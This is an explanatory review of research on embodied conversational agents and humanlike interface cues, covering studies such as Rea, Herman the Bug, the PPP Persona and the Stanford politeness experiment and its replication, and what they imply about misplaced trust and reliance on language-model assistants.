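# Humanlike interfaces and misplaced trust: what research on embodied conversational agents found, and what holds for language-model assistants

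## What embodied conversational agents were and how misplaced trust is measured

An embodied conversational agent is a computer character with a visible face or body that converses with users in speech or text, often with gestures. From the 1990s to the 2010s, researchers built these characters to teach, sell, coach and guide, and ran experiments on how people responded to them. "Agent" in this literature means the character, not software that carries out tasks alone. Language-model assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are conversational systems whose replies come from a large language model. Most lack a body, but they too have a persona, meaning a name, a manner, a personality, and sometimes a voice and a face. A persona consists of humanlike cues, which are single features that suggest a person, such as a first name or a hesitant tone. Both kinds of system raise the worry of misplaced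 trust, meaning trust or reliance greater than the system's reliability or purpose warrants. A pleasant voice does not make an answer more accurate, so if it leads people to accept more answers, some of the extra acceptance may be a mistake.

### Rea, the estate agent

Rea, short for "Real Estate Agent", was a computer-generated figure that showed people around houses. Cassell, Bickmore and colleagues (1999) described it in *Embodiment in Conversational Interfaces*. The user wore a microphone and stood before a large projection screen, where two cameras mounted on top tracked the position of their head and hands. In the paper's sample conversation, a man called Lee walks into range, and Rea turns to face him, gives its name, asks for his and offers to show him a house. A picture of a Victorian house appears behind the figure. Rea starts listing the rooms, but stops to describe the bedrooms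 when Lee looks at the figure, gestures and asks about them. When he later talks over the end of one of Rea's sentences, Rea apologises and asks him to repeat himself. The MIT Media Lab chose house sales because the job mixes business with sociable talk. Bickmore and Cassell later tested whether small talk from Rea built trust.

Speech and some of the gestures carried content. For example, Rea could praise a garden aloud while showing its extent with its hands. Other movements only managed the conversation, and the designers wrote explicit rules for these. Rea gave up its turn at once if the user began to speak, but finished its sentence first if the user only gestured. When the user paused for less than half a second, Rea nodded or said "mmhmm". When Rea had finished speaking, it looked at the user, dropped its hands and raised its eyebrows. Its replies had little content at first. In the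 1999 version, an engine modelled on Eliza, a 1960s chatbot, composed them by mirroring features of the user's last utterance.

In *Embodied Conversational Interface Agents*, Cassell argued for giving interfaces a body because every speaker of a language already knows these signals and needs no training to use them. She added that a body brings no benefit unless it executes the signals correctly. In an early test, her laboratory compared a predecessor of Rea with an identical figure that spoke the same words but made none of the movements that manage conversation. Users did no better at their task with the version that made these movements, but they judged it more cooperative and better at language, though both versions had the same language abilities.

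According to Cassell and colleagues, Ball and Bates, who also built characters, thought that humanoid figures raise expectations no interactive system can meet. Cassell and colleagues replied that such expectations make an unfamiliar machine easier to deal with. Johnson, Rickel and Lester (2000) wrote in *Animated Pedagogical Agents* that they often added behaviours to make their teaching characters appear knowledgeable or concerned, whether or not anything in the program corresponded to the appearance. They expected students to lose this impression as soon as a character failed to answer a question. That was a reasonable safeguard when a program without an answer failed visibly, but a language model that lacks the facts can still produce a fluent reply.

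### Social responses without belief

The best-known explanation of why humanlike cues work is the "computers are social actors" (CASA) thesis, which holds that people automatically apply social rules to computers even though they know computers are machines. In *The Media Equation* (1996), Reeves and Nass traced this habit to evolution, arguing that for nearly all of human history anything that behaved socially was a person, and that the brain has not had time to adapt to exceptions. As an example, they described a congressional hearing at which the entertainer Shari Lewis had her hand puppet, Lamb Chop, make a statement about television violence, and a senator then asked Lewis whether she agreed with Lamb Chop.

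CASA concerns social responses that people make without noticing, which distinguishes it from conscious anthropomorphism. Anthropomorphism is a user's attribution of human qualities to a system, but Reeves and Nass used the word for a mistaken belief that an object is human, which they considered rare and irrelevant to their results. Because people cannot report responses they don't notice, experimenters have to compare groups instead of asking for explanations. In the best-known case, people rated a computer more kindly when that same computer asked for the rating. However, automatic response and attribution are less clearly separate than Reeves and Nass made them. *Anthropomorphism of computers* (2012), an experiment with a health website, found evidence for a mindless kind of anthropomorphism, in which users evaluate a site in human terms without consciously taking it for human.

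An experiment on teamwork shows how a CASA study worked. In *Can computers be teammates?*, Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996) asked 56 students to rank twelve items by their importance for survival in a desert. Each student exchanged views with a computer and then ranked the items again. The researchers told half the students that they and the computer would receive the same evaluation, and the other half that only their own work would count. The computer gave everyone the same information. Students who shared an evaluation with the computer rated its information as better and friendlier, said they were more open to influence, and moved their final rankings closer to the computer's. Telling students that they and the computer formed the "blue team" had no effect.

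The computer's ranking in this study reflected no expertise, because the program derived it from each student's own ranking by a fixed rule. An item the student placed second might appear fifth, for example. The result is good evidence that a social framing can change what people do as well as what they report. The design could not show whether the students were wise to change their rankings.

Gambino, Fox and Ratan (2020), in *Building a Stronger CASA*, pointed out limits to the thesis. Nass and his collaborators applied it only to machines that present "enough" social cues and seem to be the source of a message rather than a channel for someone else's, but nobody has established how many cues are enough. Several later studies also contradicted the thesis. Gambino and colleagues proposed that people with long experience of machines develop habits specific to machines and apply them as thoughtlessly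 as they once applied habits from human conversation.

### The debate between Shneiderman and Maes

If people respond socially to interfaces even without meaning to, designers have to decide whether to encourage it. In 1997, Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland and Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab debated the future of interfaces at two conferences. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts from those debates.

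Shneiderman defended direct manipulation, in which users see objects on the screen, select them by pointing, and use rapid, reversible actions with feedback within a tenth of a second. His FilmFinder program plotted films as dots by year and popularity, and the user narrowed the field with sliders. He argued that users who see the whole field and cause every change can predict the system and take responsibility for the outcome. Maes defended software agents, programs that learn a user's interests, run continuously and act on the user's behalf. Her agent Letizia read ahead on the web for pages its user might like, and another, Kasbah, negotiated prices for second-hand CDs within limits the owner set. She argued that the web was too large and changeable to lay out on a screen, and that overloaded people delegate, as they do when they leave a car with a mechanic without watching every step.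 She granted that users must understand what an agent does and be able to take back control.

Shneiderman and Maes disagreed much less about humanlike faces than about delegation. Maes called it a misconception that software agents need a humanlike form. Most had none, and the most successful were nearly invisible. Shneiderman, who had found a more anthropomorphic vision in her earlier papers, welcomed the change. He objected that humanlike representations mislead designers, deceive users and weaken users' sense of responsibility, and he cited failed products such as Microsoft's Bob. The disputes about delegation and humanlike form were therefore separate, although a chat assistant that also carries out tasks raises both. A member of the audience objected that, according to research at Stanford, nobody can stop people from anthropomorphising a computer that talks. Shneiderman replied that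 speech would remain a tool for special niches, and he saw no future for the social interface. The popularity of ChatGPT and its competitors has proved that forecast wrong. It does not refute his claim that humanlike interfaces deceive users, since a popular interface can also deceive people. He wanted such questions settled by studies of real users doing real tasks.

People misjudge automation even when it has no humanlike cues. At an event in Atlanta, Alan Wexelblat took photographs with Shneiderman's autofocus camera, which Maes had suggested was a sort of agent. Almost all the pictures were useless because the camera focused on a small central area, and he had let that area fall on a poster in the background. The camera had no face, name or voice. A study that attributes misplaced trust to a persona therefore needs to compare the system with and without that persona.

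### Liking, trust, reliance and calibration

Such comparisons can come out differently depending on what the experimenter measures. Liking is the easiest to measure. Participants rate a character for friendliness or appeal, for example on a ten-point scale. Trust is a user's willingness to depend on a system. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) adopts the standard phrase, willingness to accept vulnerability to another party. Researchers usually measure trust by questionnaire. Reliance is what the user does, and researchers usually measure it by how much advice the user accepts. Some use a trust game instead. The participant receives a sum of money and may pass part of it to a partner, here the computer character. The experimenter multiplies that part, and the partner can return any amount. Publications often call the amount passed "trust", but passing it is an action and therefore a form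 of reliance.

How people rate an agent they passively watch may not predict how they act when doing a task with it. *Enhancing Human-Computer Interaction with Embodied Conversational Agents*, Foster's survey of evaluations, describes two studies by Rehm and André. In the first, people watched videos of a talking head reviewing films and judged it less trustworthy when its smile masked an expression of disgust. In the second, people played a dice game that rewards lying and catching liars against an embodied agent. Whether or not the agent's face showed clues to deception, players caught about 73% of its lies and wrongly accused it 54% of the time when it was telling the truth. Rehm and André thought the players were concentrating on the game.

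Calibration is how closely trust or reliance matches a system's actual reliability. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, distinguished misuse, in which people rely on automation inappropriately, from disuse, in which they reject capabilities it really has. They argued that trust matters most when a system is too complex for its user to understand completely, as is normally the case with language models. Later work applies the idea to single pieces of advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference. Over-reliance is accepting incorrect advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. An experiment in which the character never makes a mistake therefore cannot detect over-reliance. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) notes that researchers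 treat calibration and appropriate reliance as distinct ideas but test them in largely the same way, by varying how trustworthy the system is and recording how much people rely on it.

Counting accepted advice can also overstate reliance, because a user who already held the same opinion has not relied on the advice. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), participants made a decision, saw the AI's recommendation and then decided again. The analysis covered only cases in which the first decision differed from the recommendation. Over-reliance was the fraction of the AI's wrong recommendations that participants switched to, and under-reliance was the fraction of its right recommendations that they did not switch to. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) also measured appropriate reliance only in cases of disagreement, and it included a trust questionnaire.

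Some kinds of reliance cannot be scored against correct answers. Dubiel, Daronnat and Leiva (2022), in *Conversational Agents Trust Calibration*, cite an experiment by Ng and colleagues in which giving an agent a human-sounding name instead of a robotic one made people significantly more likely to share banking details with it. Whether that trust was misplaced depends on what the agent was for and who would receive the details, not on the agent's accuracy.

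### A worked example

Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers and 70 are right, which is close to the 71% accuracy of one of the assistants in *Adjust for Trust*. Suppose also that each user disagreed with every answer at first, so every acceptance is a change of mind. One user accepts all 100 answers. Another accepts 66 of the right answers and 6 of the wrong ones. The table adds three invented cases. A good decision in the table is either accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one.

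| User | Right answers accepted (of 70) | Wrong answers accepted (of 30) | Total accepted | Good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 70 | 30 | 100 | 70 |
| Discriminating user | 66 | 6 | 72 | 90 |
| Discriminating user, friendlier persona | 69 | 12 | 81 | 87 |
| Wary user | 35 | 3 | 38 | 62 |
| Wary user, friendlier persona | 52 | 8 | 60 | 74 |

The first user's over-reliance is 30 out of 30, or 100%. The second user's is 6 out of 30, or 20%, with under-reliance of 4 out of 70, about 6%. The second user accepted 72 answers when 70 were right, but that near match is little evidence of calibration. Somebody who accepted 72 answers at random would accept about 50 right ones and 22 wrong ones, and make only about 59 good decisions.

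Now give the assistant a warmer manner and leave its answers alone. The discriminating user accepts nine more of them, and six of the nine are wrong. Signal detection theory, a method from the psychology of perception, offers a way to check whether the user's judgement has changed. It measures discrimination as

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of right answers accepted, F is the share of wrong answers accepted, and z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Before the change, d′ is 1.58 − (−0.84) = 2.42. Afterwards it is 2.19 − (−0.25) = 2.44. The user tells right from wrong as well as before and has simply become readier to say yes.

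The same shift helps the wary user. Discrimination stays at a d′ of about 1.3, but 22 more acceptances bring 12 more good decisions, because this user had been rejecting half of the right answers. A rise in acceptance alone therefore proves neither harm nor benefit. If the wrong answers concern drug doses, accepting five more of them may do more harm than accepting 17 more right answers does good. Dubiel and colleagues, following an earlier review, complain that designers of conversational agents have tended to assume that more trust is always the goal. As the two users in the table show, an experiment has to report acceptance of right and wrong advice separately before anyone can tell whether that assumption was sound in a given case.

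### Direct and conceptual replication

One experiment seldom settles such a question, and researchers can repeat it in two ways. A direct replication follows the same procedure with new participants. For the desert study, that would mean using the same twelve items, the same scripted sentences and the same rule for generating the computer's ranking. A conceptual replication tests the same claim with a different procedure or technology. The CASA experiments were close to conceptual replications, because Nass and his collaborators took procedures from research on how people treat each other and replaced one person with a computer.

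The difference matters most when a replication fails. If a careful direct replication finds nothing, the original result becomes doubtful. But if a conceptual replication finds nothing, the original may have been wrong, it may have been right about the older machines, or the new version of the cue may have been too weak. A successful conceptual replication supports the general claim but doesn't confirm the size of the original effect.

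Tests on language models are nearly always conceptual replications. The older characters gave scripted or rule-based replies, often the same ones to every participant, whereas a language model generates new replies in response to what each user types. A researcher could make the model recite the old script, but then the experiment would hardly be testing a language model. The participants differ too. According to Gambino and colleagues, fewer than 40% of American households owned a computer in 1997 and more than 80% did in 2016, so even an exact rerun on the original equipment would involve people with different habits.

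A language-model assistant also has no single fixed character to test. Its developer trains the model to have a default manner. An operator (a business or developer that builds a product on someone else's model) can give it a new name and instructions, and the user can often choose a voice or ask for a different tone.

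## Herman the Bug: does a lifelike character help people learn?

Herman the Bug was a talkative cartoon insect that advised children in Design-A-Plant, a program about how plants survive in different environments. In *The Persona Effect* (1997), Lester, Converse and colleagues tested Herman with 100 middle school pupils, aged 12 on average. They used the term "persona effect" for their finding that a lifelike character, even an inexpressive one, can strongly improve how students perceive a learning experience. The definition covers only perception. Several later experiments that measured both enjoyment and learning found that students enjoyed a lesson more without learning more from it.

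### Five versions of Herman

Each pupil designed eight plants. For each one, the program described the sunlight, soil nutrients and water table, and the pupil picked roots, a stem and leaves to suit that environment. A dim environment, for example, requires large leaves. If the plant died, the pupil changed some parts and tried again. The first four problems involved one constraint each, and the last four involved several.

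The researchers built five versions of Herman with the same appearance and voice but different advice. The fully expressive version could play short animations with a spoken explanation, state a principle aloud without an animation, or tell the pupil which part to choose. Three other versions could each do only one of these things. The last version, called "muted", gave no advice about any plant part that the environment affected.

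The muted version still introduced itself and its spaceship, described the conditions at the start of each problem, and congratulated pupils on correct choices. It also told them which part to take when the environment didn't affect the choice. Like the other versions, it celebrated solved problems with stunts such as bungee jumping.

Pupils spent about an hour with Herman. They answered the same 13 multiple-choice questions before and after, in a different order. They then rated the program and Herman on 18 questions, most of them on a scale from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good). To discourage flattering answers, the researchers promised anonymity, asked for honest opinions to help improve the software, and left the pupils to fill in the form in private. The table gives ten of the average ratings, the average across all 18, and the versions whose users improved most on the test.

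| | Fully expressive | Narrated animations | Spoken principles | Spoken instructions | Muted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness of Herman's advice | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 4.5 |
| Help after errors | 4.8 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 4.4 | 4.6 |
| Believability of advice | 4.8 | 4.7 | 4.6 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| Clarity of Herman's statements | 4.4 | 4.2 | 4.3 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| Appropriateness of feedback | 4.4 | 4.3 | 4.5 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
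| Encouragement | 4.3 | 3.9 | 3.7 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Entertainment value of Herman | 4.3 | 3.9 | 4.1 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| Wish for Herman's help with homework | 4.5 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| Helpfulness compared with a science teacher | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.7 | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| Ease of using the program | 3.3 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Average of all 18 ratings | 4.2 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| Among the largest learning gains | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

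Pupils' ratings were a poor guide to which version of Herman taught best. Pupils who had the muted version rated the usefulness of its advice at 4.5, as high as pupils who had the fully expressive version. They rated its help after errors at 4.6, and its feedback was rated more appropriate than any other version's. But they were not among the groups that learned most. The version with narrated animations produced one of the largest gains, yet its average rating was no better than the muted version's.

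This does not prove that the children trusted Herman too much. Each pupil met only one version, so none knew what advice the muted Herman left out, and the few instructions it did give may have helped. The pupils' praise also had limits, since they gave some of their lowest ratings on the questions that compared Herman with a science teacher. None of the five versions gave deliberately wrong advice, so the experiment could not measure over-reliance.

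Lester and colleagues argued that response bias was unlikely, partly because the ratings varied between questions and between versions. That variation rules out pupils giving the same answer throughout, but spending an hour out of class with a new cartoon game could still have raised every rating.

### The missing group without Herman

Every pupil in the experiment saw Herman, so the results don't show how the children would have done without him. They might have learned from designing the plants, from the tutorial at the start, or from meeting the same test questions twice. The researchers acknowledged that practice might explain the improvement and proposed a follow-up with an "agent-less" version of the program. In another publication, however, Lester's team presented the five-version comparison as evidence that animated teaching characters improve problem solving. Gulz rejected that conclusion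 in *Benefits of Virtual Characters in Computer Based Learning Environments* because all five conditions included a character. The evidence for the persona effect has the same weakness. Children rated the muted Herman highly, but they might have liked the program as much with no Herman at all.

The statistical evidence that pupils improved is also weaker than the paper reports. For pupils' improvement between the two tests, Lester and colleagues reported an F-test result of F(1, 99) = 2.88 and p < .05, meaning that chance alone would produce a result this strong less than 5% of the time. With those degrees of freedom, F has to reach about 3.94 to meet that standard, and 2.88 corresponds to a p of about .09. A one-sided test, which counts only improvement as evidence, would bring p just under .05, so the researchers may have used one without saying so. The number may also be a misprint. The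 paper doesn't give average test scores, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

The difference between versions has better support. The five groups did not differ significantly on the first test, and the reported result for their later gains, F(4, 96) = 3.01, is above the value of about 2.5 needed for statistical significance. (Five groups of 20 should give 95 degrees of freedom, not 96, and the researchers dropped four pupils' data, but neither discrepancy changes the conclusion.) All five Hermans looked and sounded the same, so the result concerns the explanations they gave. It suggests that pupils learn more from a character that explains principles than from one that only names the right part or gives no relevant advice, though a text box with the same explanations might have worked as well.

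### The same presentation with and without a character

*The Persona Effect: How Substantial Is It?* (Van Mulken, André and Müller, 1998) supplied the missing comparison, although with adults and a different character. Its PPP Persona was an animated workman that pointed at pictures on a web page while explaining them. Thirty people with an average age of 28, recruited on the Saarbrücken university campus, watched presentations either with the Persona or without it. Those without it heard the same voice give the same explanations and saw an arrow in place of the pointing hand, so both groups received the same information.

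All participants watched two kinds of presentation. One explained four pulley systems and how their parts moved, and the other introduced ten fictitious office employees with their photographs, names, jobs and rooms. Afterwards the participants answered questions such as which way a pulley would turn if somebody pulled a rope, or which office belonged to the person in a photograph. They also rated the presentations from 0 to 4. The researchers lost two people's data to technical problems, which left 14 people in each group.

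| | Pulleys, no character | Pulleys, character | Employees, no character | Employees, character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presentation was difficult (0–4) | 1.63 | 1.09 | 2.07 | 2.14 |
| Presentation was entertaining (0–4) | 1.28 | 2.07 | 1.78 | 2.0 |
| Comprehension and recall score | 36.14 | 37.57 | 11.43 | 10.35 |

People who saw the Persona found the presentation about pulleys significantly easier and more entertaining. For the presentation about employees, there was no significant persona effect on either rating, although the character and audience were the same. The researchers suspected that a workman suited machinery better than staff introductions, and participants did rate the Persona's behaviour as much better matched to the pulleys (3.00 against 1.64).

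Test scores did not differ significantly for either kind of material. The Persona group did slightly better on pulleys and slightly worse on employees, both by roughly 0.3 standard deviations. But with only 14 people in a group, an experiment can reliably detect only very large differences, of about 1.1 standard deviations. The result rules out a dramatic benefit from the character, but a modest benefit or harm is still possible. The Persona also did little beyond pointing, moving its lips and tapping a foot when idle. Its expression stayed neutral, and an arrow could replace everything useful it did.

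The ratings of difficulty matter for misplaced trust because a student who finds material easy may stop studying it too soon. People who saw the Persona thought the pulleys were easier to understand, and according to Gulz they also rated the test on pulleys significantly easier, but they understood the pulleys no better. Gulz describes the same pattern in Moundridou and Virvou's study of a mathematics tutor, where students who worked with a character found the problems less difficult but solved them about as well as students without one. Gulz counts this as a possible benefit, because a student who feels at ease may be less afraid of failing. Neither experiment followed students long enough to show whether they became less afraid of failing or stopped studying too soon.

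### Does enjoyment lead to more learning later?

Supporters of animated teachers could reasonably reply to results like these that motivation has little time to matter in a single session of less than an hour. In *The impact of animated interface agents*, a review of the early experiments, Dehn and van Mulken (2000) considered the possibility that students would use a more entertaining tutor more often and so eventually learn more. They also complained that there were still few systematic, well-conducted studies of how characters affect users' attitudes and performance, and even fewer over longer periods.

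Höök and colleagues tested part of that argument in an experiment that Gulz reviews. People browsed a collection of web links about films, with or without two characters called Agneta and Frida who joked about the contents. Nobody had a set task, so the time people stayed was a fair measure of their interest. Those with the characters stayed for 27.4 minutes on average and those without for 20.7, but individuals varied so much that the difference was not statistically significant. The two groups remembered the same amount of what they had read. About a third of the 18 people who had the characters found them irritating or disturbing and had little wish to use the system again, so an average can hide a group of users whom a character puts off.

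*The Persona Zero-Effect* (Miksatko, Kipp and Kipp, 2010) addressed the complaint about single sessions more directly. Participants used a vocabulary trainer repeatedly, with or without an animated character. The character neither raised nor lowered motivation or learning. This result counts against the general hope that a character's appeal will turn into learning over time. Because the experiment was a conceptual replication, it doesn't show whether 12-year-olds would have tired of Herman.

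Moreno and colleagues (2001) got a more favourable result when they taught plant biology, the subject of Design-A-Plant. One group of students learned from an animated character that spoke to them. The other group saw the same graphics and read the same explanations as on-screen text, without a character. The groups did equally well on a memory test, but the group with the character did better on a transfer test, in which students had to apply their knowledge to new and fairly difficult problems. Moreno and colleagues suggested that students felt a personal relationship with the character and therefore tried harder to understand the material.

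However, the two groups also differed in that one heard the explanations and the other read them. People can look at a diagram while listening to an explanation, but they have to look away to read one. Moreno and colleagues also examined the voice and found that it contributed to learning, sometimes more than the animated figure did. Van Mulken and colleagues kept the voice in both of their versions and found no benefit from the figure. Together, the two experiments suggest that part of the apparent effect of a character comes from spoken explanation.

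### What the pooled experiments found

Single experiments of this size cannot settle whether a small effect exists, so researchers have combined them. Yee, Bailenson and Rickertsen (2007), in *A meta-analysis of the impact of the inclusion and realism*, collected 46 studies, in education and elsewhere, that compared interfaces with and without visible humanlike characters. They pooled the results of 25 of these studies and found that whether people saw a character explained only about 2.5% of the variance in their results.

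A factor that explains a small share of the variance can still make a noticeable difference to the average. In an experiment with two equal groups, explaining 2.5% of the variance corresponds to a gap of about 0.3 standard deviations between the group averages. That would place the average person in the group with the face ahead of about 62% of the group without it.

Yee and colleagues found significantly larger effects on subjective responses, such as questionnaire ratings, than on behaviour, such as task performance and memory. Carter, Loft and Visser (2023), in *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration*, give a different breakdown, in which the presence of a face explained 2% of the variance in both subjective and behavioural measures, while making the face more realistic explained 1% in subjective measures and had no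 effect on behaviour. Rounding could hide a difference between the two 2% figures, or the larger subjective effect could come from the comparisons of realism. Either way, adding a face has a small effect, and making it more lifelike has a smaller one. According to Carter and colleagues, Yee and colleagues were also concerned that participants might have responded in the way they thought the experimenters wanted.

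Carter and colleagues call the behavioural measures "behavioural trust". The label overstates what these measures show about reliance, because a person can do a task well or remember a text without having depended on the character's advice. The 2% for behaviour is evidence about performance. It is very weak evidence about whether a face makes people accept wrong answers.

Later meta-analyses covered only teaching characters. In 2013 Schroeder and colleagues combined 43 studies with more than 3,000 participants and found that students learned about 0.2 standard deviations more with a character than without one. Castro-Alonso and colleagues found nearly the same figure in 2021, using newer experiments with characters in multimedia lessons. A gain of that size would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 58th percentile. Characters therefore do help people learn, though only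 slightly. Many of the individual experiments found no significant effect, but most of them were too small to detect a gain of this size.

The average also hides differences among learners and among the subjects taught. In the 2013 analysis, characters helped schoolchildren more than university students, and they seemed to help more in science and mathematics than in the humanities. The 12-year-olds who learned biology with Herman were therefore close to the most favourable case, unlike the adults in Saarbrücken.

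Whether lifelikeness produces the benefit is less clear. Castro-Alonso and colleagues found that two-dimensional characters tended to help more than three-dimensional ones. If students learned more because the character seemed real, one would expect the reverse. Useful behaviour is a more likely cause. Adamo, Dib and Villani, in *Animated agents' facial emotions*, cite an experiment by Mayer and DaPra in which students learned more from a character with a human voice and humanlike movements than from one without them. They also cite a meta-analysis in which teaching characters that expressed or responded to emotion had moderate effects on motivation, memory and transfer. These findings agree with Cassell's view that a body helps only if it makes the right signals. A gesture, for example, can direct a student's eyes to the relevant part of a diagram.

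A teaching character can also help too much. In the training game Tactical Iraqi, a character called Samia Faris was both the learner's teammate and the coach, so she was always present, and learners tended to depend on her to tell them what to do. In later courses the developers separated the two roles. The coach began as an animated figure, was reduced in stages to a voice or a still picture, and was gone by the end, when learners had to show that they could manage alone. This evidence comes from the developers' experience, not a controlled experiment. Accuracy scores would not detect this kind of misplaced reliance, because the coach's advice could be right every time and still leave the learner unable to act without it.

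### Characters driven by language models

Herman drew on 30 animated segments and 160 audio clips, and the PPP Persona recited a prepared presentation. A character built on a language model might teach better than either because it could answer questions nobody anticipated, but a tutor without a face could give the same answers. To learn what the character adds, an experimenter still has to compare the same material with and without it, as van Mulken and colleagues did.

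The nearest experiments have tested something slightly different. In *The influence of persona and conversational task on social interactions* (Kroczek, May and colleagues, 2024), 46 people talked in virtual reality to a humanlike figure controlled by a language model, which acted as a conversation partner rather than a tutor. The researchers gave it an extravert or introvert persona and set three kinds of task: small talk, a knowledge test and persuasion. Participants found the extravert figure more realistic and engaging, but in the knowledge test the persona made no difference to how readily they asked for help. They were more confident in their answers with the model's help, whichever persona it had. As in the older work, personality changed people's ratings of the figure more than their reliance on it, though 46 people are too few to exclude a small effect on asking for help.

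In *It's All in the Personality* (2026), participants assembled LEGO models with guidance from a human expert and from three virtual instructors in augmented reality. One virtual instructor copied the expert's personality, another had a personality that research on teaching recommends, and participants customised the third themselves. The human expert gave the clearest instruction, and participants worked most efficiently with the expert's guidance. Among the virtual instructors, the recommended and customised personalities were more engaging than the copy, and participants most wanted to work again with the one they had customised. The experiment did not test what people could build afterwards without an instructor, and it had no condition that gave the same instructions without a character.

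To test this directly, a researcher would give students the same language-model tutor with or without an avatar, keep the voice in both versions, and examine the students later without the tutor. Keeping the lesson constant is harder than it was in 1998. Telling a language model to be cheerful or extravert can change the length and content of its explanations as well as their tone, so a researcher who varies the persona would also have to check the answers for accuracy and completeness. *Agents Through the Ages* (Withanage Don, André and colleagues, 2026), a history whose second author also worked on the PPP Persona experiment, still lists difficult evaluation among the field's persistent limitations. To have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit of 0.2 standard deviations found in the meta-analyses, the test would need about 390 people in each group, compared with the 14 in each group who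 learned about pulleys.

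## Politeness to a computer tutor

Lester and colleagues let pupils rate Herman in private so that they would not flatter the researchers. An experiment at Stanford University tested whether people also soften their ratings to please a computer, and it became the standard example of the CASA thesis. Reeves and Nass illustrated the familiar social rule behind it with their own book. If they telephoned a reader to ask about it, they wrote, the reader would probably say it was fine, but might be less positive if somebody else called.

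### The Stanford experiment

Nass, Moon and Carney (1999), in *Are people polite to computers?*, reported two versions of the experiment, each with 30 participants. The computer showed text in one version and spoke in the other. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the text version and described its procedure in detail.

The computer first taught the students 20 facts about American culture, such as the share of teenagers who kiss on a first date, and they indicated how much they already knew about each one. They believed that the computer was choosing from 1,000 facts to suit their knowledge, but everyone saw the same 20 in the same order. The students then took a test of 12 multiple-choice questions, which had no correct answers, though the students thought they did. The computer told every student that the same eight answers were right.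 As it went through the questions, it also praised its own teaching, with comments such as "this computer performed extremely well". This self-praise made it clear that a high rating would be the polite one.

Finally, the students rated the teaching and scoring sessions on 21 items, using adjectives such as competent, friendly and helpful. Ten students answered on the computer that had taught them, ten on an identical computer in the next room, and ten on paper. Those who answered on the same computer gave an average rating of 5.6, against 4.5 for those who used the other computer. Answers in the same-computer group also varied less from person to person. The researchers took this as a sign of white lies, reasoning that honest opinions differ more than polite ones.

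All the students had received the same lesson, so better teaching could not explain the gap. The computer had no obvious humanlike cues beyond its use of language. It had no face or voice, called itself "this computer" instead of "I", and never mentioned feelings. The students used computers every day, many of them could program, and they denied being polite to the machine. Nass and his collaborators therefore concluded that people follow the rule automatically.

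The experiment recorded what students told a computer about itself, and none of them had to depend on its advice. If they gave the higher ratings out of politeness, those ratings overstated their opinion of the tutor. Trust questionnaires use similar words, such as "competent", so politeness could inflate trust scores without making anyone trust the system more.

### The same experiment thirty years later

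In 2022 Heyselaar ran a direct replication at Radboud University in the Netherlands, using the original script, facts and questions but leaving out the group that answered on paper.

| | Stanford, same computer | Stanford, other computer | Radboud, same computer | Radboud, other computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 | 10 | 74 | 58 |
| Average rating | 5.6 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Average spread of answers to an item (standard deviation) | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2.1 |

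The difference in ratings was close to zero, at −0.03 standard deviations, compared with roughly 1.6 in the original Stanford study, as calculated from its published test result. With 132 participants, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.4 to 0.3, which rules out an effect close to the original but not a small one.

### Familiarity and the other explanations

Heyselaar's explanation is that people respond socially to a technology while it is new and stop once it becomes familiar. The Stanford students knew computers well, but mainly as tools for e-mail and word processing, so a computer that commented on their answers was new to them. She cites research in which children at first learned more from a robot tutor than from ordinary teaching, but the advantage shrank after three weeks. In another study, people who talked to a chatbot over three weeks found it less likeable with each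 conversation.

Heyselaar also sorts earlier conceptual replications by how new the technology was. Experiments with a talking navigation system in 2005 and a lost robot in 2016 found social responses, while experiments with a text-based system in 2003 and robots in 2021 did not. This sorting is not very convincing, because robots appear in both groups and were hardly commonplace in 2021. She also counts a 2018 smartphone experiment by Carolus and colleagues as a success, although smartphones were no longer new. In that experiment, people rated an unfamiliar phone equally kindly whether they answered on it or on another unfamiliar phone, and less kindly only when they answered on their own phone. Unless researchers measure how novel a machine seems to participants, they can too easily call a technology familiar after it has failed to produce the effect.

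Following the same people over time would be a better test. *One size fits all?* (Nientimp, Müller and colleagues, 2026), which Heyselaar co-wrote, followed 32 people who had never interacted with a social robot for three days. The researchers lent them a small robot called Cozmo and asked them to spend at least 20 minutes a day with it. Before and after, participants chose among items such as two blue pens and one black pen, knowing that the robot would choose next. Taking a blue pen was considerate because it left the robot both colours. Participants became no more considerate over the three days, but they came to see the robot as more humanlike. We would expect that impression to weaken if familiarity quickly wears away social responses. But three days is very short compared with thirty years, and the robot may have kept showing new behaviour throughout.

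A simpler explanation is that the original sample was small. With ten people in each group, a difference has to reach about 0.9 standard deviations to be statistically significant, so any significant result looks large even if the true effect is small. The small samples probably exaggerated the effect, but chance alone is a less convincing explanation for the whole finding, because participants were also polite in the version with a speaking computer.

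Heyselaar could not obtain the original computer model and used a modern Dell instead. This difference is a weak objection to the study, because if a bare text display was enough to trigger politeness in the 1990s, a newer one should have been enough too.

Her other caveat is more serious. People now tend to assume that computers are connected, so the participants may have thought the tutor could read whatever they typed next door, and they might have been polite on both machines. The averages fit this possibility, since both Dutch groups gave ratings as high as those of the supposedly polite Stanford group, with almost as little spread. But the Dutch and Stanford students differed in ways that make this weak evidence. The paper questionnaire would have helped, because if people were being polite to both computers, those who answered on paper should have given lower ratings.

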